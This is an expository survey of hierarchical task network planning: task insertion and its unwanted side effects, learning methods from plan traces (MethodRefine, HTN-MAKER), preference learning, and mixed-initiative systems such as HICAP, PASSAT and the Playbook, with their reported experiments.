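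The second set had ten problems about making pizza, with recipes that left out collecting the ingredients. The shortest plans had 34 to 93 actions. The version that filled all the gaps at once often carried several ingredients in one trip. The other version planned a separate trip for each ingredient, which made its plans much longer, but it was faster on half of the problems. On three problems, the version that filled all the gaps at once ran out of time before it could prove that its plan was the shortest. Both sets were small and built to suit insertion, so they are little evidence of how often real domains have gaps of this kind.

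### An added step that nobody wanted

In a hypothetical variation on the parcel example, the plane is at airport A and holds only one parcel, but it already has another customer's parcel on board, bound for city C. The methods unload a plane only after it has flown a parcel to its destination airport, so no plan for the waiting parcel can remove the one on board early. The methods' author wrote no rule against early unloading and didn't need one, because no method included it.

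An ordinary HTN planner reports failure, since loading requires an empty plane. A planner with free insertion looks for an action that empties the plane, finds "unload", and returns this plan:

1. Load the first parcel, drive it to airport A and unload it.
2. **Unload the other customer's parcel at airport A.**
3. Load the first parcel into the plane, fly to airport B and unload it.
4. Load it into the second truck, drive to the shop and unload it.

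The plan contains all nine required actions in the right order, but it leaves the other parcel at the wrong airport. A better plan would fly the parcel to C, unload it there and bring the plane back, but this takes three added actions instead of one, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan rejects it.

Conditions on methods can fail in a similar way. In the New York example, the driving method required a licence so that the agent would not learn to drive. But Pantůčková and Barták's planner also inserts actions to make the conditions of methods true. If driving lessons and the test were on its list, the planner could add both to meet the licence condition and then use the driving method, producing the plan the condition was meant to rule out.

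Insertion causes even more trouble where only the methods track the trucks' locations, as in the transport domain of Höller and colleagues. The operators there cannot check where a truck is, so an inserted unload could put a package down in a city the truck never visited.

The simplest repair for the parcel domain is to leave "unload" off the insertion list, so that every unload in a plan must come from a method. The planner can still fetch an absent plane, since flying is on the list, but it reports failure when the plane is full.

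The author could instead add a precondition to the unload operator, so that a parcel may leave a plane only at the airport it is booked to. This applies to every unload, whether a method called for it or the planner inserted it. With free insertion, the planner then finds the better plan, which includes the detour to C. Writing this precondition takes more thought than writing a list, because the author has to work out what was wrong with the unwanted action and express it as a fact.

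Some rules must hold over a stretch of time, not just when one action starts. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints* (2017), Xiao, Herzig and colleagues give the example of a robot that must always keep 10% of its battery for emergencies. It has to clean the floor, which takes a full battery, and then the table. A method writer might add a checking step between the two tasks that requires more than 10% charge. But a planner with insertion can add a recharge before the check, which then succeeds even though the robot broke the rule while cleaning the floor. Xiao, Herzig and colleagues therefore let method writers require a condition to hold in every state between two tasks. With that constraint, the problem has no plan. Adding such constraints does not increase the worst-case difficulty of planning with insertion.

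An author may also want to stop the planner from inserting anything at a particular point, such as between sealing a container and loading it. The framework of Kambhampati and colleagues allows this with a constraint that one step must come immediately before another. A planner could also insert something between checking a method's condition and taking the first real step, if it treated the check as a separate action. Pantůčková and Barták avoid this by attaching the condition to the first real step.

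### Turning insertions into methods

The actions that a planner inserts also show where the methods may be incomplete. Xiao and colleagues' program MethodRefine uses these actions to repair the methods. It solves training problems with insertion, adds the inserted actions to copies of the methods, and keeps the originals. An ordinary HTN planner can then use the enlarged set of methods without insertion.

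The difficult part is deciding which method to change. The empty flight comes between the first truck journey and the loading of the plane, so it could belong to the truck journey, the flight or the shipping task as a whole. Adding it to the truck journey would make little sense, because deliveries that need no plane would then include a flight. Adding it to the shipping task would help only with shipments of this kind. By default, MethodRefine tries the most detailed tasks first, assuming that authors are more likely to forget steps there. It produces a new flight method that brings the plane to the departure airport before loading, with variables in place of the particular plane and airport. The planner can still use the original method when the plane is already there.

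To test the program, Xiao and colleagues took working methods for three domains (logistics, satellites and stacking blocks) and deleted steps from them. They used 50 training problems and 50 test problems for each domain, and turned insertion off for the test problems.

| Steps deleted | Results on the test problems |
|---|---|
| One action from each method | Solved all of them in all three domains, with two new methods |
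| Two actions from each method | Solved all of them in logistics and satellites, but not in blocks, despite more than ten new methods |
| Two actions from each method and one compound subtask | New logistics methods were too specific to help with other problems, and blocks again remained partly unsolved |

Adding the missing actions to the most detailed tasks worked better than adding them to the most abstract ones or having no preference between levels. Actions added to more abstract tasks produced methods that fitted only the case they came from.

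Xiao and colleagues compared these results with those of HTN-MAKER, a program that learns methods from solved problems. HTN-MAKER learned 87 methods for logistics, 23 for satellites and 92 for blocks, many of them redundant. It did better than MethodRefine on blocks when more than one action was missing from each method given to MethodRefine, but worse in the other two domains. MethodRefine had an advantage because it started with most of a working set of methods. Its missing steps had been deleted from complete methods, so the researchers knew that a repair existed, whereas in a real domain nobody knows this in advance.

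The tests counted a problem as solved if the plan reached its goal, so they could not show whether an expert would have approved of the new steps. In the example with two customers, MethodRefine could write the inserted unload into a new flight method. A planner with insertion turned off could then unload other customers' parcels whenever a plane was full, and the decomposition would show this as an ordinary part of the procedure. Xiao and colleagues present their program as a way to help experts improve a domain, and an expert who reads each new method before adding it could catch this one, because the method lists the unload as a step.

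## HTN-MAKER and the learning of methods from solved examples

MethodRefine repairs methods that people have mostly written already. HTN-MAKER, the program that Xiao and colleagues compared it with, starts without any methods and learns them from solved problems. Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter introduced it in *HTN-MAKER* (2008), and Hogg's *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks* (2011) gives the full algorithm with proofs and larger experiments.

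People who use such a program supply examples instead of general rules, which can be much less work. But hand-written methods also exclude some plans, while an example shows only what somebody did. How much control people keep over the agent therefore depends on what the program learns from the examples.

### What the author still has to write

HTN-MAKER needs the same operators as any planner, along with plan traces, each consisting of an initial state and a sequence of actions that can be executed from it. The program uses the operators to compute the state after each action.

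The remaining input is a set of annotated tasks, which are compound tasks with stated preconditions and effects. In the logistics domain, where trucks carry parcels within cities and planes carry them between cities, one annotated task is enough:

- Task: deliver parcel p to place d
- Preconditions: none
- Effects: p is at d

This defines success without describing how to achieve it. Hogg argues that writing such definitions is trivial compared with writing methods. The definitions can list only facts that must be true at the end, so an author who wants something to be false must add a new fact that represents its absence.

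### One delivery, step by step

The following constructed trace uses Hogg's logistics operators. Parcel 7 and truck 3 start at the depot, which is in the same city as the shop.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load parcel 7 into truck 3 at the depot | Parcel 7 and truck 3 are at the depot | Parcel 7 is in truck 3 |
| 2 | Drive truck 3 from the depot to the shop | Truck 3 is at the depot, and both places are in one city | Truck 3 is at the shop |
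| 3 | Unload parcel 7 from truck 3 at the shop | Parcel 7 is in truck 3, and truck 3 is at the shop | Parcel 7 is at the shop |

HTN-MAKER goes through every stretch of consecutive steps in the trace, handling each one after the shorter stretches inside it. It looks for stretches where a task's preconditions hold at the start and its effects hold at the end. Parcel 7 is at the shop only after step 3, so three stretches achieve the task "deliver parcel 7 to the shop": step 3 alone, steps 2–3 and steps 1–3.

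For each of these stretches, the program works out what must be true beforehand. It does this by goal regression, which starts from the desired facts and moves backwards through the actions. If g is the set of facts wanted after action a, the set needed before it is:

R(g, a) = (g \ add(a)) ∪ prec(a), if a makes any fact in g true

R(g, a) = g, otherwise

The program crosses off the list whatever the action provides and adds whatever the action needs. It skips any action that provides nothing on the list.

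1. **Step 3 alone.** The wanted fact is that parcel 7 is at the shop. Unloading provides it, so the program replaces it with the preconditions of unloading: parcel 7 is in truck 3, and truck 3 is at the shop. The result is a method that delivers a parcel by unloading it.
2. **Steps 2–3.** The program now has a method for step 3, so it treats that step as a "deliver" task and starts from the method's two conditions. Driving provides one of them, that truck 3 is at the shop. The program replaces it with the preconditions of driving and keeps the condition that parcel 7 is in truck 3. The new method is to drive, then deliver.
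3. **Steps 1–3.** Steps 2–3 now count as one "deliver" task. Loading provides the fact that parcel 7 is in truck 3, so the program replaces it with the requirement that parcel 7 and truck 3 are both at the depot. The new method is to load, then deliver.

The program then replaces the particular parcel, truck and places with variables. It learns these three methods for delivering p to d:

| Conditions | Subtasks, in order |
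|---|---|
| p is in truck t, and t is at d | Unload p from t at d |
| p is in truck t, t is at x, and x and d are in one city | Drive t from x to d, deliver p to d |
| p and truck t are at x, and x and d are in one city | Load p into t at x, deliver p to d |

For each annotated task, HTN-MAKER also writes a method with no subtasks, which applies when the task's effects are already true. A planner with these methods can deliver any parcel within a city if a truck is already beside the parcel. To cover cases where the truck is somewhere else, HTN-MAKER needs another example, in which the truck first drives to the parcel.

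Hogg has the program learn a chain of smaller methods instead of a single method with the subtasks load, drive and unload, because a planner could use the single method only as a whole. With the chain, a planner can also finish a delivery when the parcel is already on a truck.

### How far to generalise

Hogg tested two ways of replacing objects with variables. Weak generalisation lets two variables stand for different objects unless the regression needs them to match. Strong generalisation gives each object in the trace one variable and requires different variables to stand for different objects.

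Suppose that in one trace the truck starts at the parcel's destination, drives to the parcel, picks it up and returns. Under strong generalisation, the method for fetching the parcel applies only to trucks that start at the destination. Weak generalisation removes this accidental restriction.

Weak generalisation can also make a method too general. The "drive, then deliver" method above allows x and d to be the same place, so a planner could drive the truck from the shop to the shop, still have the parcel to deliver, and repeat this forever. Strong generalisation prevents this by requiring x and d to differ. Under weak generalisation, the order of the methods matters, and a planner that tries the unloading method first avoids the loop.

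Hogg's planner always tried the first method that applied. In the satellite domain, it solved fewer test problems after HTN-MAKER learned from one of the later examples. Hogg believes a new, more general method replaced an older one near the top of the list and led the planner into a loop.

### Methods that undo each other

Regression does not guarantee that the learned methods will work together. Hogg gives an example in which the task is to build a pile with block A on B and B on C. From one trace, the program learns to put B on C and then carry out the smaller task of getting A onto B. From another trace, it learns a method for that smaller task, which begins by taking B off whatever it is standing on. A planner that follows both methods correctly puts B on C, takes B off again, and puts A on B, leaving C on its own.

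HTN-MAKER can prevent this by ending every learned method with a check that the task's effects hold. If they don't, the planner backtracks. The taxi method that left the traveller at home would fail this check. Alternatively, the program can learn only methods in which the last subtask is the original task again and no other subtask is compound. Hogg proves that either measure ensures that a completed task has its stated effects. Hogg's experiments used the final check, and it never failed.

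The delivery methods all have the restricted form, with subtasks in a fixed order and recursion only through the last one. These restrictions make a domain easier to analyse in advance.

### How many examples it takes

Hogg generated 400 small problems in each of five domains and had FF, one of the automated planners from the 2002 competition, solve them. In each of five trials, HTN-MAKER learned from 300 of the solved problems. As it learned from more examples, an HTN planner tried the other 100 problems, with 30 minutes for each. The table gives results for weak generalisation. Pruning removes a method when a more general one has the same subtasks.

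| Domain | Share of test problems solved | Methods after 300 examples, with pruning | Without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | Over 40% after one example, 80% after five, nearly all in the end | 146 | 1,001 |
| Logistics | All, after at most 62 examples | 42 | 230 |
| ZenoTravel | 90% after four examples, all after ten | 11 | 4,212 |
| Satellites | Nearly all without pruning, noticeably fewer with it | 20 | 66 |
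| Rovers | Slowest to improve, and still improving after 300 examples | 152 | 764 |

The program improves quickly at first because a few common strategies solve most problems in these domains. The remaining problems involve rare situations, many of which the program cannot handle until they appear in an example.

The choice of examples makes a large difference. In one logistics experiment, six well-chosen examples were enough for learning to solve every problem with a single parcel. But choosing them requires knowing the domain well, so part of the authoring work remains. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, report a similar trade-off for a learner that gets its missing methods from a language model. It learned everything it needed for the tests from an expert's short list of training problems, but writing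 the list took extensive domain knowledge and considerable effort.

Hogg also compared the learned methods with methods he had written by hand, on much larger problems and with a limit of one hour per problem. The hand-written methods solved every problem. The learned methods, with weak generalisation and pruning, solved 94% in logistics and at least 99% in each of the other domains. They took about twice as long as the hand-written methods in logistics and satellites.

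The learned methods were much slower in the rovers domain. The planner had to finish collecting and sending one piece of data before starting the next, so a rover might return to the same spot several times. Hogg's hand-written methods partly avoided this by using extra tasks he had defined for the purpose. HTN-MAKER can learn methods only for the tasks its author has defined.

These results show that the learned methods solve new problems, but not how much human work the program saves. Hogg proposed a study in which engineers would prepare the input for several learning programs, but did not carry it out. He also wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet used a program of this kind to build methods for a new real-world domain.

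### What other learners need

Other programs split the work between author and learner differently. *CaMeL* (Ilghami, Nau and colleagues, 2002) starts with methods whose subtasks are known and learns when they apply. HDL, from the same group's *Learning to do HTN planning* (2006), learns whole methods. Zhuo and colleagues worked on traces with missing information in 2009 and 2014. In *Automatically Learning HTN Methods from Landmarks* (2024), Li, Nau and colleagues introduced CurricuLAMA, which removes the need for hand-written annotated tasks. In *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (2010), Li, Cushing and colleagues set out to learn how a particular person likes to do things.

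| Program | Input | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Plan traces and the subtasks of each method | When each method applies |
| HDL | Traces that include an expert's decompositions | Complete methods |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2009 | Full decompositions, with incomplete and noisy states | When methods apply, and the operators |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2014 | Partly observed traces and annotated tasks | Operators and methods |
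| HTN-MAKER | Operators, traces and annotated tasks | Complete methods |
| CurricuLAMA | Operators and classical planning problems | Annotated tasks and methods |
| Probabilistic HTNs | Sequences of actions | Tasks, methods and how often the person uses each method |

HDL usually needed no more than about 200 traces to learn everything it could. With half as many, its methods usually solved more than three quarters of the test problems. But each trace has to record how the expert broke the task into subtasks, so the expert supplies the hierarchy one example at a time. *Learning Task Knowledge and its Scope of Applicability in Experience-Based Planning Domains* (2019) notes that most learners depend on a human expert for this structure.

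CurricuLAMA starts from landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every plan that solves a problem. For example, if only planes travel between cities, a parcel bound for another city has to pass through an airport. The program turns landmarks into annotated tasks and orders the learning from simple tasks to complex ones. HTN-MAKER's procedure then learns the methods.

### What the examples leave out

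The trip to the park shows what a program can miss when it learns from results. Suppose the travel operators stay the same, except that paying the driver makes the fact "fare paid" true, since HTN-MAKER does not handle quantities. The author defines the task "travel to y" with the effect that the traveller is at y, and supplies a one-mile walk and a paid taxi ride as examples of good behaviour.

HTN-MAKER learns from the walk example that a traveller at x can get to y by walking. The learned method has no distance limit because the walk operator does not include distance. HTN-MAKER learns from the taxi example to call a taxi and ride, but not to pay, because paying does not help bring the traveller to the park. Although both examples followed the rules, the learned methods allow a ten-mile walk and an unpaid ride, which the two hand-written methods excluded.

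The author could add "fare paid" to the effects of travelling, but then walking would no longer achieve the task, so travelling by taxi would need its own annotated task. The author therefore has to know the rule and state it as an effect. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that several of these learners consider only the goals of a task and omit knowledge of the procedure.

CaMeL and HDL would keep the payment because they require more input from the author, who has listed payment among the subtasks. CurricuLAMA requires the least input, and its landmarks cannot preserve the payment. Landmarks belong to every solution, so they cannot distinguish a paid ride from an unpaid one.

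In Hogg's main experiments, the planner FF produced all the traces by searching for any sequence of actions that reached the goal. If the travel operators included hitchhiking, a classical planner might well choose it, and HTN-MAKER would learn it as a method. Methods learned from such traces make planning faster, but they contain no human judgement about which means are acceptable.

### Learning a person's preferences

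Li, Cushing and colleagues also use hitchhiking as an example. Their traveller takes the train or bus and loathes hitchhiking, although it would get them there too. Their program treats each observed plan as a sentence and looks for a grammar that could have produced it. The grammar has to account for every action, so buying a ticket stays in the plan whether or not it helps the traveller arrive.

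The program repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring actions or tasks and replaces it with a new task. It also looks for repetition, such as several train rides on one day pass. When it has a grammar that covers all the plans, it finds the most likely decomposition of each and estimates the probability of every method:

probability of method m for task Z = (times m replaces Z) / (times Z appears)

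If "travel" appears 100 times and the train method replaces it 80 times, the train method gets a probability of 0.8. The program then repeats the decompositions with the new probabilities until the probabilities stop changing.

Li, Cushing and colleagues tested this on simulated users, each a hand-written set of methods with probabilities. They measured how far the learned model's plans diverged from the user's, with 0 meaning no difference. With 100 plans from each user, the divergence was 0.04 in a logistics domain and 0.52 in a mining game.

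The mining user clears rock with a laser, which is fast but destroys any gold directly behind the rock, so the user switches to a bomb for the last rock. Despite the higher divergence, the learned model allowed only plans in that order.

A person's choices also depend on what is possible. A student who would like to drive may walk every day for lack of money. The researchers therefore propose a correction that compares each choice with the alternatives available at the time. Suppose a student chose the car 30 times and the train 10 times when those were the options, and the train 20 times and walking 10 times when the options were train and walking. The student prefers the car to the train by 3 to 1 and the train to walking by 2 to 1, and therefore the car to walking by 6 to 1. Another 200 days when walking was the only option would not change these ratios. The correction assumes that a person's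 preferences do not depend on what is available, and it requires a record of the alternatives for each choice.

This recovers some of what HTN-MAKER loses, but a probability does not show why a person avoids something. Hitchhiking could be missing because the traveller dislikes it, an employer forbids it or nobody offered a lift. The model's methods also have no conditions, so they cannot express "prefer trains in Europe" or the two-mile limit on walking.

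A person can supply some of the missing information by correcting the learner. In *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024), a system for creating tutoring software, a user names the tasks, demonstrates them and gives feedback that the program uses to decide when a learned method applies. For example, rejecting a long walk gives the program information that no successful example contains.

### Whether people can read the result

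Hogg writes that even in the best cases HTN-MAKER learns "far more methods" than a human expert would write. The 42 methods it learned for the logistics domain all serve a single task, but Hogg describes the domain in seven cases, such as a parcel that is in the right city but has no truck nearby.

Regression causes much of this growth. The "load, then deliver" method requires the depot and the shop to be in the same city, a condition that matters only for the drive after loading. If the parcel were going to another city, the loading method would also include conditions about airports and planes. The program therefore learns several methods for the same first step, depending on what comes later. A human author would write one method for moving a parcel by truck and use it at both ends of the journey.

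The decompositions also explain less about the purpose of each action. A hand-written hierarchy can show that a truck is driving to the airport to meet a flight, but in the learned delivery methods the task above every action is "deliver".

Hogg suggests giving the program separate annotated tasks for transport within a city and between cities, which might produce fewer and clearer methods. But a person would then be designing part of the hierarchy again. *Automating Hierarchical Task Network Learning*, a dissertation that includes CurricuLAMA, instead recognises recursive patterns to learn more general methods.

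Programs that invent their own tasks create a different problem, because readers have to work out what each task means. The logistics model of Li, Cushing and colleagues, for example, has tasks named S₀ to S₅. Their program also used up to 60% more tasks than the original model in larger random tests. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) builds hierarchies from recordings of Minecraft play without labels for the actions, and identifies the skills only by number.

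None of these projects tested whether people could understand the learned methods, so the evidence on readability is mostly method counts. Newcomers in the 2021 drawing study struggled with a far smaller domain, so 150 methods would probably be difficult too. HTN-MAKER's libraries at least include the preconditions and effects of compound tasks, which the author has to write and which reduced mistakes in that study.

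An author who cannot read a whole library can still have a planner search it for unwanted plans, as in the purchasing example. Such a search could reveal the unpaid taxi ride, but it covers only the rules the author thinks to check.

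## HICAP: evacuation planners who choose the decomposition themselves

Programs such as HTN-MAKER collect human judgement before planning starts, as examples and task definitions. A person can also supply judgement during planning, by picking the method for a task or writing its subtasks. Researchers call this mixed-initiative planning because a person and a program both make decisions about the same plan.

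HICAP (Hierarchical Interactive Case-Based Architecture for Planning) is a prototype that the US Naval Research Laboratory and the University of Maryland built for planning evacuations of civilians from dangerous places abroad. Nau and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a human expert in charge: people can encode only part of the necessary knowledge for a planner, and a flawed evacuation plan could have dire consequences.

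### What doctrine leaves open

In a typical evacuation, troops occupy a site such as an embassy, collect the evacuees, take them to a safe haven and withdraw. Military doctrine lists the tasks, but staff who plan by hand can miss one. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues (1999) give an example in *HICAP* from Operation Eastern Exit, the 1991 evacuation from Mogadishu. Doctrine requires troops to inspect evacuees before military transport, but nobody gave this task to a ground team, and one evacuee produced a weapon during a helicopter flight.

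HICAP's task editor is meant to prevent such oversights. The team entered more than 200 tasks from doctrine, along with the usual chain of command and the unit responsible for each task. Staff can quickly see whether every task has a unit.

Doctrine gives little detail on how to carry out many of the tasks, and commanders sometimes have to depart from it. For example, doctrine calls for a small command team to arrive before the main force, but in Eastern Exit the two went in together because the danger was so immediate. In a second paper, *Using Guidelines to Constrain Interactive Case-Based HTN Planning*, Muñoz-Avila, McFarlane and colleagues (1999) conclude that in large organisations automatic planning is "neither feasible nor desirable", because users must observe and control how the plan develops.

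Many tasks from doctrine have only one method, which has no conditions, so HICAP shows them already broken down. For tasks that can be done in several ways, the user chooses among stored cases, each of which is either a standard operating procedure or a record of what people did in a past operation. The user can select a standard procedure only if all its conditions match the situation, but can select a past operation that matches only partially.

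### One planning session

The two 1999 papers follow a user through part of a plan:

1. The user looks over the main tasks, deletes any that are irrelevant and changes the units responsible where necessary.
2. The user selects the task of choosing assembly areas. Standard procedure is to gather everyone at the embassy, but HICAP also lists alternatives and some questions about the situation.
3. One question is whether there are hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees. The user answers "uncertain", and a case for exactly that situation moves to the top of the list.
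4. The user selects this case, which has two subtasks: send an unmanned aircraft to look, and determine whether hostile forces are present.
5. The user expands the second subtask and chooses the alternative in which the aircraft finds hostile forces.
6. After another question, HICAP suggests a case from Eastern Exit. Its subtasks are to assign an escort and take the evacuees to the embassy under its protection.

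The aircraft hasn't flown yet, so the user is planning for one possible result. The user can go back and choose other cases to make contingency plans.

HICAP ranks cases with a simple formula:

score = (matching answers − conflicting answers) / number of questions in the case

If a case has four questions, and the user's answers match two and conflict with one, the case scores (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. HICAP also shows the unanswered questions, starting with those that occur most often among the listed cases. A later addition, described in *Active case-based reasoning for lessons delivery systems* (1999), searches lessons from past operations and displays any relevant ones while the user edits the plan.

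These suggestions depend on accurate records, but the two 1999 papers give conflicting accounts of Eastern Exit. In one, an escorted transport gathered all the evacuees at the embassy. In the other, no escorted transport was available and only some evacuees were gathered there. A commander who chose the escort case because it had worked before would need to know which account was right.

### How SHOP and NaCoDAE share the work

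The first version of HICAP had no automatic planner. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues (2001) added SHOP, the planner from the 2000 competition, in *SiN* ("SHOP integrated with NaCoDAE"). NaCoDAE is the component that displays the questions and cases. SHOP and NaCoDAE share a task list and a state. SHOP can use the user's answers as facts, and the effects of its simulated actions help determine which cases apply.

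Only one component is in control at a time:

- If SHOP is in control and has a method that applies to the current task, it uses the method and keeps control. If it has none but NaCoDAE has cases for the task, control passes to NaCoDAE.
- If NaCoDAE is in control and the user selects a case, NaCoDAE keeps control. If there are no cases, or the user rejects them all, control passes to SHOP, provided SHOP can break the task down.
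- If neither rule applies, SiN backtracks to an earlier choice. If there is none left, it stops and reports failure.

For example, SiN has two cases for choosing transport to the evacuation site. The helicopter case requires available helicopters and has one preference, fine weather. The ground case requires available vehicles and has two preferences, rain and no imminent danger to the evacuees. Suppose both kinds of transport are available, it is raining and the evacuees are in danger. With the 1999 formula, helicopters score (0 − 1)/1 = −1 and ground vehicles score (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the ground case ranks first. Preferences affect only the ranking, so the user may still decide that speed matters more than the weather and choose helicopters.

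If neither helicopters nor vehicles are available, neither case applies. Unless SHOP has a method that applies, SiN has to backtrack to earlier choices or fail. The user can then write a new decomposition in HICAP's task editor.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues proved that if SiN returns a plan, SHOP could have produced the same plan from any complete set of methods consistent with SiN's methods and cases. But if SiN fails, they proved only that at least one such set would also yield no plan. A real-world solution may still exist that nobody has written down.

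The rules for passing control also affect which decisions the user makes. SHOP plans without user input while its own methods apply, so an author who writes a SHOP method for choosing transport may take that choice away from the user. Supplying only cases leaves the choice with the user.

### PASSAT: sketches and advice

SRI, where Sacerdoti built the first HTN planner, took a different approach with its plan-authoring system, PASSAT. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004) write in *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates* that planning software had had limited success outside research, and that a major obstacle was users' lack of control over it.

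PASSAT's templates are a form of HTN method. For each task, the user can apply a template, write the subtasks, drop the task or have the program expand it automatically (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, 2003). The program keeps an agenda of unfinished tasks, values still to choose and conditions it couldn't confirm.

The user can also sketch a plan by naming a few tasks at any level of detail, and PASSAT then looks for complete plans that include them. If the templates allow no such plan, it identifies the problem and suggests repairs. According to *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*, PASSAT handles two kinds of problem: actions whose conditions don't hold, and actions that don't belong in the plan.

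Advice is a general instruction about the plan, such as using no more than three landing zones for a special forces mission. PASSAT monitors the plan as it develops and warns the user about violations. The user can drop the advice if necessary.

Users can also override conditions in the templates. Myers and colleagues say a user might do this because they have newer information, know that the condition is too strict in this situation, or want to explore a possibility. In the travel example, a traveller with $4 could override the two-mile walking limit and go on foot, and could override it just as easily if it were a doctor's order.

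HICAP is stricter about standard procedures, but its users can still edit any part of the plan by hand. In both systems, the methods limit only what the program may do on its own. An organisation that also wants to limit its staff needs a separate control, such as requiring someone else to approve certain changes.

### The Playbook: calling a play

HICAP and PASSAT assume that the user has time to work through a plan. The Playbook, from Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), is for operators of unmanned vehicles, who may be busy with something else. It is named after a sports team's shared book of plays, which lets a coach start a complicated manoeuvre by calling its name. *A playbook interface for mixed initiative control of multiple unmanned vehicle teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes an interface intended to let operators express what they intend and also "stipulate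 or constrain the methods" that the vehicles use.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator chooses one of three plays, such as "Airfield Denial", and must specify a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner, so five selections can be enough to plan a mission with several aircraft.

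An operator who wants more control can open the play and work on its parts. The approach to the target, for example, always includes taking off and flying to at least one location, but the operator can choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out. The operator can specify details down to the individual actions, or stop at any level. If the instructions can't be carried out, perhaps because the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach the target, the planner reports this.

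In a later version for reconnaissance drones, a modified SHOP2 turns the operator's request into flight commands. Robert Goldman adapted SHOP2 to handle actions that take time. Nau and colleagues report that the system is intended for people under time pressure who are not trained drone operators. It controlled drones in a detailed simulation through the same interface that real drones use.

The combat prototype let operators require things, such as a particular staging point, but not forbid them. Miller thought that adding prohibitions like "do not fly through this valley" would be fairly easy. Without them, an operator who wanted to avoid the valley would have had to specify a route around it.

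Short commands also leave much unsaid. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that an American football captain who calls for a long pass doesn't need to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. A machine lacks this background knowledge unless somebody builds it in. SIFT's later systems relied partly on the drones' existing safety behaviours, such as returning to a set point after losing the control signal. Miller wanted the Playbook to go further and warn the operator before starting a play that would leave a drone low on fuel.

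### Who makes which decision

| Decision | HICAP with SiN | PASSAT | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which task to expand next | The user in the task editor, or SHOP in a fixed order | The user, or the program in automatic mode | The operator for as many tasks as they open, then the planner |
| Which method to use | The user when choosing a case, otherwise SHOP | The user, or the program in automatic mode | The operator picks the play and any details, and the planner does the rest |
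| Which resources to use | The user assigns units to tasks | The user picks from suitable values or enters another | The operator, or the planner if the operator leaves it open |
| Whether to set a condition aside | The user, by choosing a partly matching past case or editing by hand | The user | The planner reports that the plan is impossible |
| Whether to accept the finished plan | The commander and staff | The user | The operator, if they take time to review it |

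The programs also do routine work that people find difficult or tedious. HICAP tracks which unit has which task, PASSAT rechecks conditions after each change, and the Playbook's planner checks whether a partial plan can work.

### What the tests measured

The main test of HICAP covered one decision, how to move 64 evacuees to an embassy through territory with hostile forces. The researchers ran each of the four options in a military simulator, ten times against enemies with anti-tank missiles and ten times against enemies with anti-air missiles. The table shows average casualties, with evacuees counted individually and military forces counted as teams.

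| Plan | Anti-tank missiles: evacuees | Anti-tank missiles: friendly teams | Anti-air missiles: evacuees | Anti-air missiles: friendly teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured trucks | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Armoured trucks with tanks | 3.2 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport helicopters | 56.0 | 7.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| Transport helicopters with attack helicopters | 0 | 0.8 | 20.0 | 6.3 |

The person using HICAP didn't know which missiles the enemy had and gathered information through HICAP's questions. The user chose escorted helicopters when the enemy had anti-tank missiles and escorted trucks when it had anti-air missiles. No evacuees were hurt in either case. The researchers compared these choices with picking at random, always sending an escort, and always sending trucks with tanks, the most common plan in real evacuations.

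HICAP did better than all three overall, but its advantage over the common plan was narrower than it looks. The two plans were identical against anti-air missiles. Trucks with tanks averaged 3.2 evacuee casualties against anti-tank missiles, with a standard deviation of 10.1. One run with 32 casualties and nine with none would give exactly these figures, so the difference in evacuee casualties may come from a single bad run. The difference in friendly losses, 7.4 teams versus 0.8, is more convincing.

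The test is also weak evidence about military planners, because a researcher operated HICAP. The alternative strategies didn't account for the enemy's weapons, so a short checklist that included those weapons might have done as well. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were preparing a larger experiment on complete evacuation plans, and hoped that military planners would eventually evaluate the system.

The 2001 tests of SiN used simulated users who always selected the highest-ranked case. In a travel domain, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues gave these users a preference for a bus, train or plane between Washington and New York, and the plans reflected it. Users who preferred planes had the shortest trips, at 375 minutes on average, but missed connections reduced their success rate to 77%. Trips for users who preferred trains took 466 minutes and succeeded 94.3% of the time. In an evacuation domain, a preference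 for helicopters led to evacuee casualties of 11%, compared with 16% for ground vehicles. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that real people might produce better or worse plans.

Neither test measured how long planning took. The 2003 paper on PASSAT describes a demonstration but reports no trial with users. A 2005 workshop at the planning conference ICAPS listed gaining users' acceptance and measuring the effect on planning performance among the challenges for mixed-initiative planning as a whole.

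Experiments with people provide better evidence for the Playbook idea. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues had participants supervise up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Participants could call plays, steer the robots by hand or do both. They performed best when they could do both, although they reported a slightly higher workload. In another experiment, flexible interfaces led to better results than restricted ones with four robots, but not with eight. The game used a simple version of the Playbook, so these experiments tested the value of calling plays rather than SHOP2's planning.

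### Steering plans from language models

Language models can now write hierarchical plans without human-written methods. The user then has to judge a plan that may contain steps nobody approved in advance, and recent studies have tested whether seeing and editing the plan helps.

*SHRIMP* (2026) describes a system that turns spoken or written requests into hierarchical plans for a robot. The experiment compared a version without a visible plan, one that displayed the plan, and one that also let people edit it. People who could see and edit the plan rated transparency and control higher than people who saw no plan. Ratings for the version that only displayed the plan did not differ significantly from those for either of the others. The researchers conclude that people need both features, but the results don't show how much editing adds. Editing was most useful for exact values that are hard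 to put into words. Usability scores were below average for all three versions.

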